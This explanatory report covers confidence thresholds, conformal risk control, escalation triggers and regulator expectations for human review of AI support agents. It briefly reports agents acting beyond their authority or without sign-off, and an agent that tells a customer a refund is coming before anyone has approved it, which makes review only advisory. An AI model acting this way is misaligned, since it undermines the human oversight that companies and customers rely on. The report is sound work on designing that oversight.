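Reviewing some drafts can be worth the cost even if reviewing all of them isn't. Suppose that half of the 20 errors in 1,000 drafts are in the 100 drafts with the lowest confidence scores. A reviewer who catches only a third of errors then saves an average of $10 per draft in that group, which is more than the $3 cost of reviewing each one, but only $1.11 per draft in the other 900.

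*GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, sets out the standard form of such a rule. Software accepts an answer if its score is at or above a threshold and otherwise defers it, for example to a person. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Raising the threshold usually lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, selective risk. In deferral, unlike abstention, the surrounding software decides, so a company can change the threshold without retraining the model.

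A better score reduces errors without reducing coverage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers and used the result as a score. On science questions at 80% coverage, a small model, Qwen-7B, had an error rate of 27.1% with this self-check, compared with 36.9% with a score based on the average likelihood of the answer. On questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the self-check was less accurate than another simple likelihood score. A self-check can also be harmful if the model is more confident in its wrong answers. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a fuller selection method on medical question answering with retrieval. It let through unsupported critical claims at a rate of 2.6%, compared with 4.9% for thresholds alone at the same coverage.

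Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review different agents would need. Sixteen agents searched patient records to answer 750 audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence as a percentage, and answers below a threshold went to review. The reliability of the whole system is then

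share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of review

The researchers chose each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if there was 95% confidence that the system was at least 76% reliable. No clinician took part, and the researchers assumed review would resolve 90% of cases correctly.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
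| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest accuracy of review that would still qualify | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two models were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet needed a quarter less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Even so, these figures imply that about 16% of the answers Sonnet gave without review were wrong.

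A threshold also works only if the confidence scores are fine enough to separate the cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only way to meet the requirement was to send every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, but 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold was much stricter than necessary. A company should therefore compare agents on its own cases at several reliability targets.

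### What conformal risk control guarantees

A company may want to guarantee a maximum error rate among the drafts it sends unread. Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold that does this. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a version with four steps:

1. Collect a sample of outputs with their scores, and label each one right or wrong.
2. Start with a very strict threshold. Calculate the error rate among the outputs above it and add a margin for sampling error.
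3. If the total is within the target, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

In the simplest version, the margin is √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n), where n is the number of outputs above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If δ is 10% and 1,000 outputs above the threshold contain no errors, the margin is 3.9%, so this version can't certify a 1% target. A second version accounts for how much the results vary, and its margin here is only 0.7%.

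The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the average error rate above the threshold is within the target. It does not cover any particular message, so a customer could still receive a badly wrong answer.

Some targets also require the company to hold back many drafts. If the overall error rate is μ and the target is α, any method must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the drafts. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% means withholding at least 4%, even if the score ranks every error below every correct answer. Real scores rank them much less accurately. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. The best version of the method certified only 80, though none of those exceeded its target when tested.

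The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled sample. Suppose 1% of the drafts above a shop's threshold were wrong when the shop set it. The shop then shortens its return window but leaves the old page in the index. If 5% of those drafts are about returns and all of them now give the old rule, the error rate rises to about 6%. A score that measures how well each draft matches its source would not change.

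In Kotte's tests, 15 of 25 set-ups exceeded the 10% error target when the method used earlier items to set a threshold for later ones. A version that adjusted the threshold after each result reduced this to one of 25. But when the threshold came from one dataset and the test items from another, both versions exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. The models made errors on 40% to 84% of the new items, so meeting the target would have required withholding a large share of the outputs.

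A stricter monitor kept all 16 cases within the target by withholding any output it could not certify. However, it had to be given the right answer for every case, including those it withheld, but a support desk usually learns of an error only when someone complains. A company should therefore label new samples after a policy change or product launch. Chatrath and colleagues recommend rerunning the whole test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles.

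### Triggers that don't depend on a score

A company can also hand over cases because of what they contain. There is evidence behind some common triggers, while others are mainly convention.

| Trigger | Basis |
|---|---|
| No supporting document | Evidence: models often answer anyway, as Joren and colleagues found |
| Conflicting documents | Evidence: misleading passages produce wrong answers even when the prompt tells the model to abstain |
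| A promise of money | Mainly convention, supported by the size of the possible loss |
| Legal or health content | Evidence of frequent errors, but sending every case to a person is convention |
| A disputed account | Some evidence: agents in the simulated bank believed customers over the bank's records |
| A request for a person | A legal right in some cases, otherwise convention |

This evidence mostly shows that agents make errors in these situations. It doesn't establish that handing the case over leads to a better reply, which also depends on the person who takes over the case.

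Conflicting documents need their own trigger because a model can be confident and wrong about them. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) trained a detector for wrong answers that a model gave with more than 70% confidence, all of which a 70% confidence threshold would have accepted. The detector used features of the question and the retrieved documents as well as the model's uncertainty.

The cost rule also supports using money as a trigger for review. If a false promise costs $1,000 instead of $300, the same $3 review saves an average of $6.67 per draft even when it catches only a third of errors, so it is worth its cost. A company could set the trigger by amount, so that a person approves a $900 refund but the agent handles a $10 one.

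Companies often choose the exact thresholds by judgement. arc42, which publishes templates for software documentation, gives sample requirements for a support assistant. The assistant must decline to answer if no passage reaches a set relevance score. In a weekly test, at least 98% of factual claims must be supported, and the sample that reviewers check must contain no unsupported claims about matters such as prices or legal terms. The template includes no measurements to justify these limits. If 98% of claims are supported and errors are independent, about 22% of messages with 12 claims could still contain an unsupported one.

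### What regulators expect

Regulators generally expect companies to supervise their agents, but do not require a person to approve every reply.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (CMA, 2026) in March. Under this guidance, a business is as responsible for its agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. Breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA asks for "a human in the loop" who actively checks the agent's decisions, and for someone with appropriate experience to regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. It does not specify how many exchanges to read or whether to read messages before they are sent. One example in the guidance is an agent that fails to apply an extended returns policy, the error in the washing machine case.

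According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, the CMA also expects safeguards such as getting the user's confirmation before high-risk actions, keeping audit logs and having clear processes to escalate complaints.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) gives consumers who buy financial services at a distance a right to reach a person if the company uses online tools such as chatbots. The right has applied since 19 June 2026. Consumers can request and obtain human intervention before they sign a contract, and "in justified cases" afterwards, in the same language as the pre-contract information. There are exceptions where other EU laws already require explanations, as they do for mortgages and insurance. The directive doesn't cover questions to a shop about ordinary goods, such as a washing machine.

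Member states have to write the directive into national law. Ireland's new regulations let consumers ask for a person instead of an AI chatbot when buying financial products online, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026).

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, covers generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Plyler's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025) explains that firms should test their AI tools regularly and monitor prompts and outputs. Chatbot replies can count as correspondence or retail communications, which existing rules require firms to review and keep. FINRA also warns about agents that act without human sign-off or exceed their authority, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

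The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects consumers to delegate more of their financial activity to AI. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, describes a shift from activity led by people to services that run continuously on their behalf. The FCA will keep its existing rules on consumer outcomes and senior managers' responsibility, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The law firm expects clarification of how these rules apply to autonomous AI.

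### When the handover fails

Escalation prevents an error only if the right person receives the case in time and has the information to resolve it. Research on thresholds usually doesn't examine whether these conditions are met. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) leaves open how to design human review for withheld cases. In the clinical audit study, the assumed 90% success rate meant no threshold could make the system more than 90% reliable.

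Cases can go to the wrong place, as nearly a third did in LinkedIn's routing test. They can also arrive faster than people can handle them. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 emails a day and hands over 30% to staff who can answer 250. The queue grows by 50 a day. After ten working days, 500 customers are waiting and a new case takes two days to reach a person. If the company clears the queue by lowering the threshold for sending answers without review, more wrong answers reach customers.

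Staff may also hurry and miss errors. In the earlier example, a review that caught 90% of errors gained $2.40 per draft. If reviewers under pressure caught only a third, the review would lose $1 per draft, and a dashboard that counted completed reviews would not show the change. The company should therefore set its thresholds to suit staff capacity and keep measuring how many errors reviewers catch when they are busy. Staff capacity also matters under the EU directive, which requires a financial company's contact channels to let consumers reach it quickly and communicate efficiently.

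If the agent hands over a case with only its own summary, the employee may lack the context to notice a mistake. The note "customer is outside the 90-day return window" would lead an employee to repeat the wrongful refusal of the washing machine return. The employee needs the customer's own messages, the passages the agent retrieved, the log of its tool calls and the reason for the handover. Much of this can come from records the company already keeps. For example, arc42's template requires the system to store the prompt, the retrieved sources, the answer and its citations for every answer it samples.

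The software must also wait for the employee's decision. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action still goes ahead, from an effective gate, which blocks the rejected action. If a support agent asks an employee to approve a refund but tells the customer the money is on its way before anyone has answered, the review is only advisory.
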